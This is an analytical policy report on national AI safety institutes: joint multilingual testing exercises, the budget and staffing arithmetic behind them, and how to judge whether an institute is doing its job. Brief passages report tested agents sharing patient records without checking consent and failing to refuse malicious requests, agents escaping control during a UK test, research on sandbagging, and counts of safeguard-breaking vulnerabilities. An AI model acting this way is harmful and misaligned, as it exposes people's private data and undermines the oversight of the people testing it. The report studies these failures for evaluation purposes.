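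Adan and colleagues compared these records with twelve African evaluation projects. In one, the research community Masakhane designed a test in six African languages but ran it partly on free credits from OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. OpenAI could have withdrawn the credits. In another, South African universities tested how well models recognise the mood of tweets, using their own computers and some paid cloud services. They could choose their methods, publish and continue without asking a provider. Among the twelve projects, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

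The pattern is less surprising than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The ratings also depend on how they treated funding. They counted a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the charity couldn't easily withdraw it midway, but counted a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's. Grants and credits both run out eventually, so relying on either would be a problem for an institute that needs to test models for ten years.

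The obstacle was sometimes a lack of research teams rather than a lack of money for equipment. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study in Barcelona, where researchers did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. The hospitals could have afforded the card, but they lacked a team with the expertise and authority to design the study.

### What Kenya gained

In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's team reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. Five months later it had a larger role, writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and building the simulated tools for them. The team also translated the full task set into Swahili, reviewed the results and helped to analyse the cyber tests. France also supplied new tasks, but took them from an existing benchmark.

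The Kenyan team found that the two agents passed 35% of the Swahili tasks overall. The weaker one refused none of the malicious requests for sensitive information and often switched to English halfway through an answer. The stronger one agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented.

Singapore needed this help because the two AI judges' ratings differed from those of Kenya's reviewers on about 38% and 42% of the Swahili results, so automatic scores alone would have been badly wrong. The table compares what Kenya received in July 2025 with the four kinds of help.

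| Kind of help | What the published record shows for Kenya |
|---|---|
| Training | Practice in writing tasks, translating tools, reviewing answers and reading transcripts |
| Tools | Guides for reviewers and a calculator for the results, but no stated right to keep using the tasks |
| Models and computing power | None; Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform |
| Authority | Choice of ten tasks, but no control over the scoring and no strand to lead |

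Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya's design authority grew while its infrastructure authority did not. They would not expect more resources on the same terms to change this, because the lead institutes would still decide what to test.

That conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic about the February exercise. Anyone can download the two models, and Singapore put the test data online for public use. Gemma 2 has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a single high-end AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting one for a day to repeat the 700 or so Swahili prompts would be cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used processors of this class for about 20 hours to study speech recognition, with funding from an American foundation. Kenya could therefore repeat the February exercise fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with the July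 one because one of the agents ran on a closed model.

A standing programme also takes much more than a single rerun, because it needs people and equipment every time a new model comes out. Sources disagree about how much of this Kenya has. Adan and colleagues credit its institute with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but found no public record of dedicated computing power. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, is also named in the reports on the second and third exercises, so they probably knew about Kenya's work and did not consider it an institute.

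In June 2026, Kenya's government set up a cabinet committee to steer the national AI strategy and make the country a regional leader in responsible AI, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee could fund computing power for testing, but its many other tasks, such as creating jobs and improving public services, will compete for the same money.

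### Canada had a similar role

Canada's record suggests that Kenya's role wasn't simply a result of being poorer than the other countries. Canada is a high-income country with a federally funded institute, and it has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either. It translated and reviewed Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both and worked on the cyber transcripts. Japan co-led the February exercise and ran its own tests, but in July it only translated, reviewed and analysed.

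Joint tests can therefore divide the work unequally even among countries that all have the means to run models. One practical reason is that when a single institute runs every language on the same platform with the same settings, differences in the results are more likely to come from the languages. But there are also scientific reasons to let others run the tests. Australia and Japan repeated parts of the February exercise on their own systems to see whether the set-up had affected the results, which only an independent run can show.

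Income may still affect what a country can do after a test. Canada can do things differently next time, and its partnership with Britain already includes shared computing resources. Kenya may have no one to ask for help if it wants to run the next test itself. The two countries' entries in the table look almost alike, but Canada may have had a choice that Kenya lacked.

### What the records cannot show

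The published documents don't show whether either country chose its role. Kenya may have asked to run its tasks and been refused, or it may have preferred to spend its time on Swahili. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants.

Seven of the 29 records are blank, all of them from the pilot, whose report names only the three leads, so the comparison rests on the other 22. Even in those, a missing entry means only that nobody recorded the role, and reports may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work. The documents also sometimes disagree. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the July exercise, whereas Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain.

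Connecting the division of authority with the quality of the tests is even harder. In July the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, languages that none of the lead institutes represented. Adan and colleagues note the pattern without claiming that one caused the other. The February results give good reason for caution, because the AI judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was one of the leads, while the disagreement in Swahili was no more than 5%. A shortage of training text in some languages, or harder tasks, could explain the July results just as well.

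### Singapore and Japan in Southeast Asia

Singapore has led or co-led all three exercises, which makes it the obvious source of help for its neighbours, but the exercises did little for those countries. Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia in the February test, and the models sometimes confused it with similar languages. The July test included none. Neither test covered Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, although Indonesia alone has more than 280 million people.

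Singapore has done more through its own programmes. In late 2024 its media and technology authority brought together participants from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, for a contest to find cultural bias in language models. Participants chose examples of bias that mattered in their own societies, which gave them some say over the content as well as practice in testing. But a contest ends after a few weeks, and governments that want to test new models after that will need a team and a budget.

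Japan has contributed mostly data and diplomacy. A Japanese research institute supplied one set of the prompts for the February exercise, and Japan's AI safety institute had it translated into the other languages so that testers elsewhere can reuse it. Several Southeast Asian governments also belong to the group of countries that support Japan's Hiroshima AI Process. Agreeing to its principles may give officials a reason to want the means to check whether developers follow them, but it doesn't provide those means.

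### British help for new institutes

Britain helps other countries mainly by sharing tools and methods. UK AISI contributed its statistical framework, HiBayES, to the July 2025 exercise so that the Network's members could see how specialists analyse uncertain results. In July 2026 it showed members its newly released Engineering Playbook.

Help to particular countries is less visible. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, in The Standard, reports that the British High Commissioner spoke about Britain and Kenya's partnership on AI safety at a meeting in Kenya in September 2026. Such a partnership could involve lending staff or computing time, or only occasional meetings. Britain could make its help easier to judge by publishing what each partner received and what that partner can now do alone.

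New institutes can also get help from experts in their own countries. For the July exercise, Australia drew on a national research agency, a university, a non-profit and specialist companies. It ran its own tests in both later exercises, although it had never led one. A government that already has AI researchers can start by connecting them with its officials, and ask foreign institutes only for what is missing.

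### The proposal for an African institute

Many African countries lack most of this capacity. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states they measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need.

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute as one of five measures. The others are policies to protect the rights of the people most exposed to harm, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. They define safety more broadly than the first wave of institutes did, and include risks such as deepfakes in elections, hate speech that inflames ethnic conflict, job losses, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for cloud services.

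A shared institute makes sense for a continent where few countries could afford their own. One team could maintain tests for many languages and rent computing power in bulk. It could also ask developers for access on behalf of more than a billion people, which a company would find harder to ignore than a request from one small country.

The institute would be hard to keep independent. The same proposal describes fears that governments in Zimbabwe and Uganda could use facial recognition against their opponents. If those governments helped to choose the institute's director and priorities, the institute might avoid testing the systems they had bought. Funding from cloud companies would create the dependence that the proposal warns about, and foreign aid can end after an election in the donor country. The institute would need several years of guaranteed funding from more than one source, and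 rules that let it publish without a member state's permission.

Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek helped write both the proposal and the study of the joint exercises. They had argued for an African institute before they concluded that Africa needed lasting institutions of its own. Readers can check the study's coding because it includes the evidence for each record, but the study wasn't written by neutral observers.

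### A first step or a lasting dependence

The best argument for joint exercises is that people learn testing by doing it. A new team can find out how hard it is to translate a tool or judge a borderline answer before it has to defend its own results. Kenya went from reviewing answers to writing tasks in five months. Starting this way is also safer because simulated tools can't damage real systems. That matters because even UK AISI has lost control of agents during a test.

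The opposing argument is that the arrangement favors the leads. They gain translations and local knowledge that would be expensive to buy, and can present the result as the work of ten members. The other participants gain experience but still have to wait for the next invitation. If this continued for years, Kenya would still be unable to run a test, even though the leads had become better at testing in Swahili.

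The evidence partly supports both views. Kenya's growing role shows that participation can lead to more responsibility. But Singapore and Britain led every exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. The Network has since focused on guidance and discussion, which help countries that can already run tests more than those that can't. Participation needs follow-up, and Kenya has had none in the 17 months since July 2025.

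Changing the next exercise would not cost much. Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant should get direct access to the models and computing power, lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it, and keep the right to publish and to reuse the tests. The lead institute could rerun a sample of each country's tests to check that the results are comparable. Australia, France and South Korea ran their own tests in July 2025, so the Network's members know how to combine such results.

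This would work best with open-weight models. Few developers would send an unreleased model without safeguards to ten sites, and a breach at one new institute could lead developers to cut off the others. Open models are also good for practice because the best of them are only months behind the closed ones, and people in countries with little money are likely to use them. A new institute could ask developers for closed models once it had shown that it can test safely and keep information confidential.

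## Dividing staff and money among the objectives

The same people often test new models, write guidance, advise ministers and train foreign colleagues. An institute that promises all of this has to decide who will stop doing one job to start another. A large institute can usually do several of these jobs at once, but a small one may spend most of its year testing new models.

### What the institutes have

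Britain and the United States publish the most useful recent figures. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, but it did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

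CAISI has a base budget of $11 million. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requested another $16 million and 34 more posts for the financial year that began in October 2026. This would bring the total to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) give the total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, probably because they include an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work. Congress was still considering the budget when they presented these figures in June.

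The figures for other institutes are older and come from comparisons by CFG and by Araujo and colleagues. Neither could establish how much Japan or France was spending.

| Institute | Money | Date of figures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Current website; October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | $11 million a year, plus $16 million requested | Financial year 2027 | About a dozen in 2024; 34 more posts requested |
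| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 | – |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | – |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up | 2022 | – |
| Japan and France | Unclear | 2024 | – |

Even with the full increase, CAISI would have less than half of UK AISI's current annual budget. The two budgets don't cover the same things, because CAISI can also call on staff elsewhere in NIST, which had 93 AI posts in 2026.

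### What the American increase would pay for

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign systems. It would spend the other $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations of frontier models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

Pay and benefits would take only about a third of the increase in the first year. Research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications would take most of the rest. NIST expects hiring delays, so the 34 posts would provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time workers that year. The increase comes to about $640,000 per full-time worker, more than three times the highest salary on NIST's list. A government that budgets for a new institute by adding up salaries will therefore have too little money for its other expenses.

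The new posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two specialists in cyber attacks and one "AI standards architect". None of the job titles refers to work with other countries, and the extra travel budget is $95,000. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. One was to shape the international environment in favour of American AI, but none was to help other countries test AI for themselves. The United States has largely left capacity building out of the centre's plans, which avoids one conflict between objectives.

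The same budget would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by 35%, keeping its 150 posts but leaving less for contracts, grants and equipment. CAISI's duties include biological threats, so its testers may get less help from the rest of NIST while their own numbers grow.

### A worked example

Suppose developers release 12 frontier models a year and an institute spends 24 person-weeks testing each one, for example with six people working for four weeks. The institute also takes part in two joint exercises a year, at 30 person-weeks each. Assume each employee works 44 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training.

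The tests take 12 × 24 = 288 person-weeks and the exercises take 2 × 30 = 60, for a total of 348 person-weeks whatever the size of the institute. The table shows how much staff time remains for other research and everything else.

| | 10 staff | 40 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks available | 440 | 1,760 | 4,400 |
| Left with 12 releases | 92 (21%) | 1,412 (80%) | 4,052 (92%) |
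| Left with 24 releases | Short by 196 | 1,124 (64%) | 3,764 (86%) |

If releases double, the ten-person institute would need five more people to keep up. It can handle at most 15 releases a year, which would leave almost no time for anything else. The 40-person institute would also lose research time, but it could still run a serious programme.

The percentages overstate how much spare time even the larger institutes have, because guidance, grants, management and advice to ministers also take up some of the remaining time.

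### How realistic are the assumptions?

Published accounts give the length of a few tests but not the staff time behind them. UK AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, but it had spent months building the network for the test.

A rough check against NIST's plans suggests that 24 person-weeks is too low for an evaluation that includes designing new tests. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. If the 25 full-time workers did nothing but produce the four extra reports, each report would take 275 person-weeks. The real figure must be lower, because they would have plenty of other work, including research and tests that never become public, but the gap between 275 and 24 is large.

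Underestimating the work per test would matter a great deal for a small institute. If each test took 48 person-weeks, 12 releases would need as much work as 24 do in the example, and the institute of ten would again be 196 person-weeks short.

New tests can also use up the remaining time. UK AISI and its partner spent five months on Zero Energy. If five people had worked on it full-time for 20 of those weeks, they would have used 100 person-weeks, more than the ten-person institute has left in a year with 12 releases.

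Yearly totals also don't show when the work arrives. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model and OpenAI released two. On the example's assumptions, testing all three would take 72 person-weeks, so an institute with four weeks to do it would need 18 people at once. The institute of ten couldn't finish even if it stopped everything else, and the institute of 40 would have to take nearly half its staff off other work.

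### Urgent tests against long research

Tests of a new model are tied to its release date, while a study of how to detect sandbagging can usually wait another month. An institute that always does the urgent work first may therefore put off the study for years, even though the findings would make all its tests more reliable.

CAISI's budget request would strengthen this tendency. Its only performance measure for the extra money is the number of rapid-testing reports CAISI publishes. Managers can raise that number by running existing tests on another model. Finding out why a test gives misleading results would not count towards it, and might delay a report. Congress could correct this by also asking CAISI each year which methods it had improved and which older results it no longer trusted.

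In Britain, the pressure has come from a series of new tasks. The Cabinet Office announced UK AISI's work on AI agent incidents in October 2026, while the institute was also evaluating the latest generation of models. The next month, the Prime Minister's Office added the standards for the G20, and Andy Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries.

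The £120 million may pay for some of this. HM Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, but didn't mention help for other countries. The standards will probably come first, because they have a deadline and the help for other countries doesn't.

Delays can have causes other than overwork. The Business and Trade Committee complained about its long wait for a meeting with the institute, but it didn't blame a shortage of staff, and poor organisation could explain the delay just as well.

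An institute can protect long research by reserving time for it. If the institute of ten set aside a quarter of its year, it would have 110 person-weeks for research. After the two joint exercises, it would have 270 left for testing, enough to cover 11 of the 12 releases. It could skip a model that differs little from the previous version.

A director may object that a fixed reserve for long-term research could keep qualified staff from testing an unusually dangerous new model. An institute could let its director suspend the reserve for a few weeks, as long as the researchers get the time back later in the year. Without that condition, the director would be tempted to treat every release as an emergency.

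Some research also saves more staff time than it takes. Suppose an institute spends 60 person-weeks on better testing software, which cuts the work on each model from 24 person-weeks to 18. With 12 releases a year, it saves 72 person-weeks in the first year, more than it spent on the software. A small institute benefits most from such savings, but it also has the most trouble finding the first 60 person-weeks.

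UK AISI also pays universities, through its grant programmes, to do some of the long-term research. Its staff still have to choose the projects and read the results, but the university researchers can keep working when a new model is released.

### Secrecy against sharing with partners

A partner institute would often learn most from material that better-equipped institutes have to keep secret, such as an unreleased model, a private set of tasks or a detailed record of a successful attack. This secrecy can limit capacity building even when both institutes want to cooperate.

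In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Britain will face the same kind of choice when it decides what to show the countries that accept Burnham's offer.

The same applies to a private test such as Zero Energy, which developers must not see in advance. If UK AISI gave copies to nine partners, it could leak from nine more places. Software for running tests is easier to share, because it doesn't lose its value when more people use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators in Britain and abroad.

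Older tests are safer to share. UK AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, no longer distinguishes well between the strongest closed models, but it still works for many open-weight models, and a new institute is most likely to start with those. Once UK AISI no longer needs to keep the design private, it could give the range to trusted partners and train their staff to use it.

Sharing also uses staff time, because somebody has to remove the confidential parts of each report and check that the rest still makes sense. If each report took two person-weeks, 12 reports would take 24, which is about a quarter of the time the institute of ten has left but less than 2% of what the institute of 40 has. A small institute should therefore decide before a test starts which parts it will share, so that its staff can keep the confidential material separate as they work.

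### Frontier risks against local languages and uses

An institute in a country with no frontier developer has to choose between studying the dangers that worry larger institutes and studying how its own citizens use AI. Kenya's team worked on both in the July 2025 joint exercise.

Suppose testing one model in one local language takes three person-weeks, including the time of fluent reviewers. Testing 12 models in three languages would take 108 person-weeks. The institute of ten has 92 left after its frontier tests and joint exercises, so it can't do all the language tests even if it spends all the remaining time on them.

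The institute could test only half the new models for frontier risks and free 144 person-weeks. This is often the better choice, because other countries can use the results of a frontier test. If UK AISI finds that a model can break into a company's network, Kenyan officials don't need to repeat the whole experiment to know that Kenyan companies are at risk. But if nobody in Kenya checks whether the model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, quite possibly nobody elsewhere will.

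The country risks depending on foreign institutes for warnings about the most serious dangers. Those institutes may publish late, leave out details or lose access to a model. A small institute should therefore keep at least one or two people who can judge foreign results and repeat a few tests on open-weight models. It doesn't need to match UK AISI's whole programme.

The choice is harder when a risk is both local and advanced. An agent that commits fraud in Swahili needs some of the same skills as one that does so in English, so a tester who knows only the language may miss how the agent works. A joint team from two institutes would probably find more than either could alone.

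### What institutes can gain by specialising

Specialisation would let small institutes share the work of testing. Suppose three institutes, with ten people each, all test the same 12 releases. Each institute has 92 person-weeks a year left for other work. If they divide the releases so that each tests four, each has 284 person-weeks left, or 65% of its time. Together they gain 576 person-weeks a year, which is more than the total staff time of one institute.

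The institutes would lose a second opinion on each model, but they could restore it by having two institutes test each one. Each institute would then test eight models and have 188 person-weeks left, about twice as many as when every institute tests every model.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to coordinate, and it assumes that each institute can use the others' results. Officials who have to advise a hospital or a power company will need more than a summary showing that a model passed. Before dividing the work, the institutes would have to agree on their methods and on what confidential information they could exchange.

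Developers may not want to work with all three, either. Some told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, not because it was the first institute. CFG called this evidence anecdotal, but the preference makes sense because each new tester takes up engineers' time. Smaller institutes will find it easier to divide tests of open-weight models, which they can download without asking the developer.

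Institutes could also specialise by subject, with one becoming expert in biology, for example, and another in fraud. This suits fields where tests take years to develop. But if the only institute with experts in biology loses its funding, its partners lose their source of advice on the subject, so at least one other institute should know enough to take over.

### Japan's early choice

Japan's institute specialised in a different way. It began mainly as a meeting place and said it did no research and development of its own. This avoided the cost of a large technical team and left original research to other Japanese organisations.

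The boundary between research and standards work was never very clear, because an organisation can hardly tell companies how to test a model without finding out which tests work. In its 2024 comparison, CFG described the Japanese institute's role as research and development because the institute was working out how to design evaluations and looking into possible standards.

The institute has since moved further into technical work, helping to lead a joint exercise and setting up its own evaluation and research team.

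The Japanese approach is still reasonable for a government that wants to start quickly, especially if companies need guidance more than another tester. But such an institute should, from the beginning, employ some people who can run a model. Otherwise it will have to accept other institutes' results without being able to check them, and it may need years to build a technical team when it wants one.

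An institute can also pursue its objectives one at a time. CFG distinguishes governments that mainly gather information about AI from those that try to steer it, and suggests starting by gathering information while staying able to act quickly later. A new institute could follow this advice by spending its first year on tests and contacts with other institutes, then writing guidance once it knows which risks matter most in its own country. By then, however, companies may have settled into bad habits.

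### Dividing the work within one country

Britain is also spreading work on AI risks across several bodies. The October 2026 package from HM Treasury includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats using AI, and £70 million for a centre to look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £10 million a year will pay for research on how AI affects jobs. UK AISI can therefore concentrate on what AI models can do, while other bodies use AI for defence or study its effects on workers.

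This division spares the institute three more tasks, but the new bodies may compete with it for scarce specialists. The biosecurity lab will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If UK AISI finds a serious fault in one of those models, another part of the government will have a reason to hope the finding does little damage.

The bodies will need to agree on who handles problems that don't clearly belong to either one. For instance, the institute may discover that a model can help design a dangerous virus, while the lab has the scientists who can judge how serious that is. A few staff who work for both would help, provided their managers agree in advance whose deadlines come first.

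### Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals for UK AISI

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that UK AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on early access to models. The institute could no longer take that access for granted, and other public bodies and American non-profits were increasingly competing with it. They also warned it not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they called "its most critical asset".

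One of their proposals is to make the institute a centre of support for Britain's AI assurance industry. They report that the industry has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. In a 2025 plan, the government estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. The forecast is a poor basis for deciding how many people the institute needs, because meeting it would require extraordinary growth.

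Their plan for Inspect is more practical. They want it to become the standard testing software for public bodies, non-profits, assurance firms and AI companies. New firms would save the cost of building their own, and British firms could recruit people who already knew the software. The government would have to keep paying to develop Inspect.

Improving Inspect is probably the best use of staff time in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan, because it would serve all three objectives. Better software speeds up the institute's own research, gives companies a common tool and helps foreign institutes that can't afford to build one. But anyone can use Inspect, so foreign firms would benefit too, and Britain's commercial advantage might be smaller than Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect.

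Another proposal is for the institute to help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. This would take fewer people than testing every system, but the institute would have to keep the requirements up to date and deal with complaints from firms that failed to qualify.

Another proposal is for the institute to lead international research on neglected subjects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AI verification, which checks whether claims about how a system was developed and tested are true. They also suggest ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. The institute would develop a research programme with the funding agency ARIA and help choose its priorities.

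Working with ARIA would fit the warning against turning the institute into a research funder, because ARIA already has the staff to award and manage grants. The Cabinet Office has promised more details of its support for British work on verification, so ministers may be receptive.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe the institute could be an honest broker in this field because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But it depends on American companies for unreleased models, accepts money from two of them for a grant programme and tests Chinese models together with CAISI, which makes it less neutral than that suggests. It could still produce methods that both sides trust if it published them in enough detail for Chinese and American researchers to check.

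The proposals would need more people than ending pre-release tests could free. In the worked example, an institute with 100 staff would gain 288 person-weeks, only 6.5% of its time, if it stopped testing new models. Five full-time engineers on Inspect would use 220 of those weeks, and the remaining 68 would be too few for two full-time researchers on verification. The real saving could be several times larger if tests take more work than the example assumes, but without testing the institute would also lose much of the knowledge that makes its advice valuable.

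Burnham's offer to other countries would add to the workload. If UK AISI gave each of ten countries the equivalent of one full-time specialist for a year, it would need 440 person-weeks, or a tenth of the working time of 100 staff. The institute could pay for this with part of the £120 million, provided it can find the specialists. Ministers should say how many people they expect each new task to take, and which existing work the institute can reduce if it can't hire them.

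## Judging whether an institute is meeting its mandate

Institutes mostly report their outputs, such as the number of models they tested or papers they published. Effects are changes in what others do or can do because of that work, such as a developer repairing a safeguard, a minister changing a decision, or a partner country running a test without help. Governments fund institutes for their effects, but outputs are much easier to count.

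Outputs still matter, because an institute controls them and can answer for them, while their effects depend on other people. If UK AISI documents a serious flaw in a model in good time and the developer releases it anyway, the institute has done its job even though the public is no safer. Responsibility may then lie with the ministers who gave the institute no power to make the developer act. A review should therefore look at both the institute's work and what others did with it.

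### Measures for each objective

The table suggests ways to measure an institute's effect. Many developers publish a report on each new model, often called a system card. These reports are the best public place to look for evidence of repairs.

| Objective | Measure | Where to find the evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Serious faults that a developer repaired after the institute reported them | System cards; the institute's retests | The developer may have known already, or may mention only the faults it fixed |
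| Research | Expert time needed to break the safeguards of successive models | The institute's test records | Testers get better, and the developer may deserve the credit |
| Outside engagement | Decisions that changed after the institute's advice | Ministers' letters, committee evidence, instructions to departments | Ministers may quote advice that suits a decision they had already made |
| Outside engagement | Organisations that regularly use the institute's tools or guidance | Companies' procedures; other testers' reports | Download figures include people who tried a tool once |
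| Capacity building | Tests that a partner designed, ran and published alone | The partner's reports | The partner may have had the skills before |
| Capacity building | Whether the partner still tests new models a year after the help ended | The partner's later reports | The partner may keep its results secret |

The share of faults repaired can differ widely depending on how repairs are counted. Suppose an institute reports 20 serious faults and the developer announces that it has fixed 15. The institute has time to retest only six of the repairs and finds that four work. The developer can claim to have repaired 75% of the faults, while the institute can confirm only 20%. If the six repairs are typical, about ten of the 15 work, so the best estimate is 50%.

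None of these figures shows whether the developer would have found the faults without the institute. The two could agree that, before the test, the developer will deposit a sealed list of the faults it already knows about. Any fault the institute found that was not on the list would count as its contribution, though the developer might have found some of them later.

### What UK AISI's department counted

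UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to over 100 technical staff. It named the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement. These are nearly all outputs. The access agreements come closest to an effect because they changed what companies were willing to do, but they enable testing and don't make any model safer by themselves.

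The count of models tested isn't much use for judging a single year. According to Hansard, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested "over 30" models since its foundation in November 2023. The same figure appeared in the accounts nine months later. The institute surely tested more models in between, but a reader can't work out how many.

DSIT placed UK AISI under an aim called "technology you can trust". The aim's only numerical indicator is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. This indicator doesn't measure the institute's work, which could be excellent or nonexistent without affecting it.

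DSIT did measure effects elsewhere in the same accounts. It reported that Consult, an AI tool for analysing responses to public consultations, had saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours on three consultations. Prevented attacks are harder to measure than saved hours, but the department could at least have reported how many faults developers fixed.

The institute's own reviews have the same emphasis. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) chose ten achievements from his time as director and the months before it, and put the Trends Report first. The AI Security Institute's progress report of May 2024 mainly listed new posts, a tool, an office and hires. That was reasonable for a six-month-old body that had to recruit people before it could affect anything, but the same defence is weaker after three years.

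### Repairs to models

Ministers and commentators have described the vulnerabilities UK AISI found in very different terms. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that its testing had found "a large number" that companies fixed before release, according to Hansard. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number found before release at "dozens" and linked the claim to DSIT's accounts. But the accounts' chapters on performance, governance and staff don't contain a count of vulnerabilities.

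Hansard records a third, far larger figure from June 2026, when Narayan said that the institute's biggest study of attacks on AI agents had identified "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". This doesn't contradict the figure of dozens, because the study was separate from the tests before release. It may also have counted each successful attack, whereas a tester working with a developer would count each underlying weakness. A minister could truthfully use the larger figure to impress Parliament, but it wouldn't help an MP compare this year with last.

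An institute that finds more faults isn't necessarily better. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested for the Trends Report, so finding another is no surprise. The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is a better measure because it relates to how hard a criminal would have to work. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, breaking the safeguards of one took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking the other's. Still, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend or show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

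The clearest public example of an institute's testing having an effect is GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the model's safeguards after UK AISI tested it, although nobody outside the company knows whether the fix was complete.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Readers can check the first claim in developers' system cards. A developer has little reason to credit a government with finding its mistakes, so an acknowledgement there is better evidence than a minister's statement, although a company may also want to look cooperative. The second claim is harder to check because companies seldom announce that they postponed a release, or why.

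### Decisions, tools and partners

UK AISI's effect on government is easiest to see in cyber security, where ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued warnings soon after its tests. A less prominent project may have had a more direct effect. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search government software for unknown flaws, aiming to fix them before attackers could use them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre led the sessions, working closely with specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC.

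The number of serious flaws the teams fixed would be a measure of effect, but three organisations would share the credit. The project also tests whether the institute's evaluations matter outside a laboratory. The UK government points out that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

DSIT calls the Inspect tool "an international reference point". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, which is firmer evidence because those institutes could have used something else. The evidence would be stronger still if another institute had found a fault in Inspect and a developer had fixed it.

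The evidence is thinnest for capacity building. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, but a country can open an institute that can't test a model. Australia's institute meets the stricter measure of running its own tests, but it relied heavily on Australian researchers, so Britain can claim only part of the credit. Britain would have a better case if it could name a partner that couldn't run tests before receiving British help and now can.

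### The same measures applied to Japan

Japan's smaller institute looks different on each measure. Its model runs in the February 2025 joint exercise are good evidence that it could test alone, but it ran none in the July exercise. Someone who looked at only one exercise could conclude either that Japan had a working test team or that it had none. The answer should become clearer once the institute's evaluation and research team has published a few tests of its own.

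For outside engagement, Japan's institute has produced guides and a crosswalk to the American risk framework. These have had an effect if companies have changed how they test products or avoided doing the same compliance work twice. Companies hold that evidence, but the institute can easily get it because most members of its evaluation working group come from the private sector. It could ask them each year what they changed. Members might exaggerate to please the institute, so it should also ask to see the old and new procedures.

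Japan's main contribution to other countries' capacity is a set of test prompts, which it had translated for reuse. The number of languages they were translated into is an output. An effect would be, for example, an institute in Southeast Asia using the prompts to test a model its citizens rely on, and Japan could look for this in that institute's publications.

### What only companies and governments can know

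A developer knows which faults it had already found, how serious they were and whether a test delayed a release. The UK's AI Security Institute knows some of this, and says its close work with companies enables it to "support their safety-related decisions". Outsiders can't tell whether that support changed a decision or came after the company had made one.

Government holds other evidence that the public cannot see. Outsiders cannot tell whether ministers acted on a secret warning or ignored it, and they cannot observe an attack that was prevented. The published results also reveal little about individual models. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute aggregated its results to show broad trends. This protects companies' secrets but prevents readers from checking whether a particular developer fixed the problems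 testers found.

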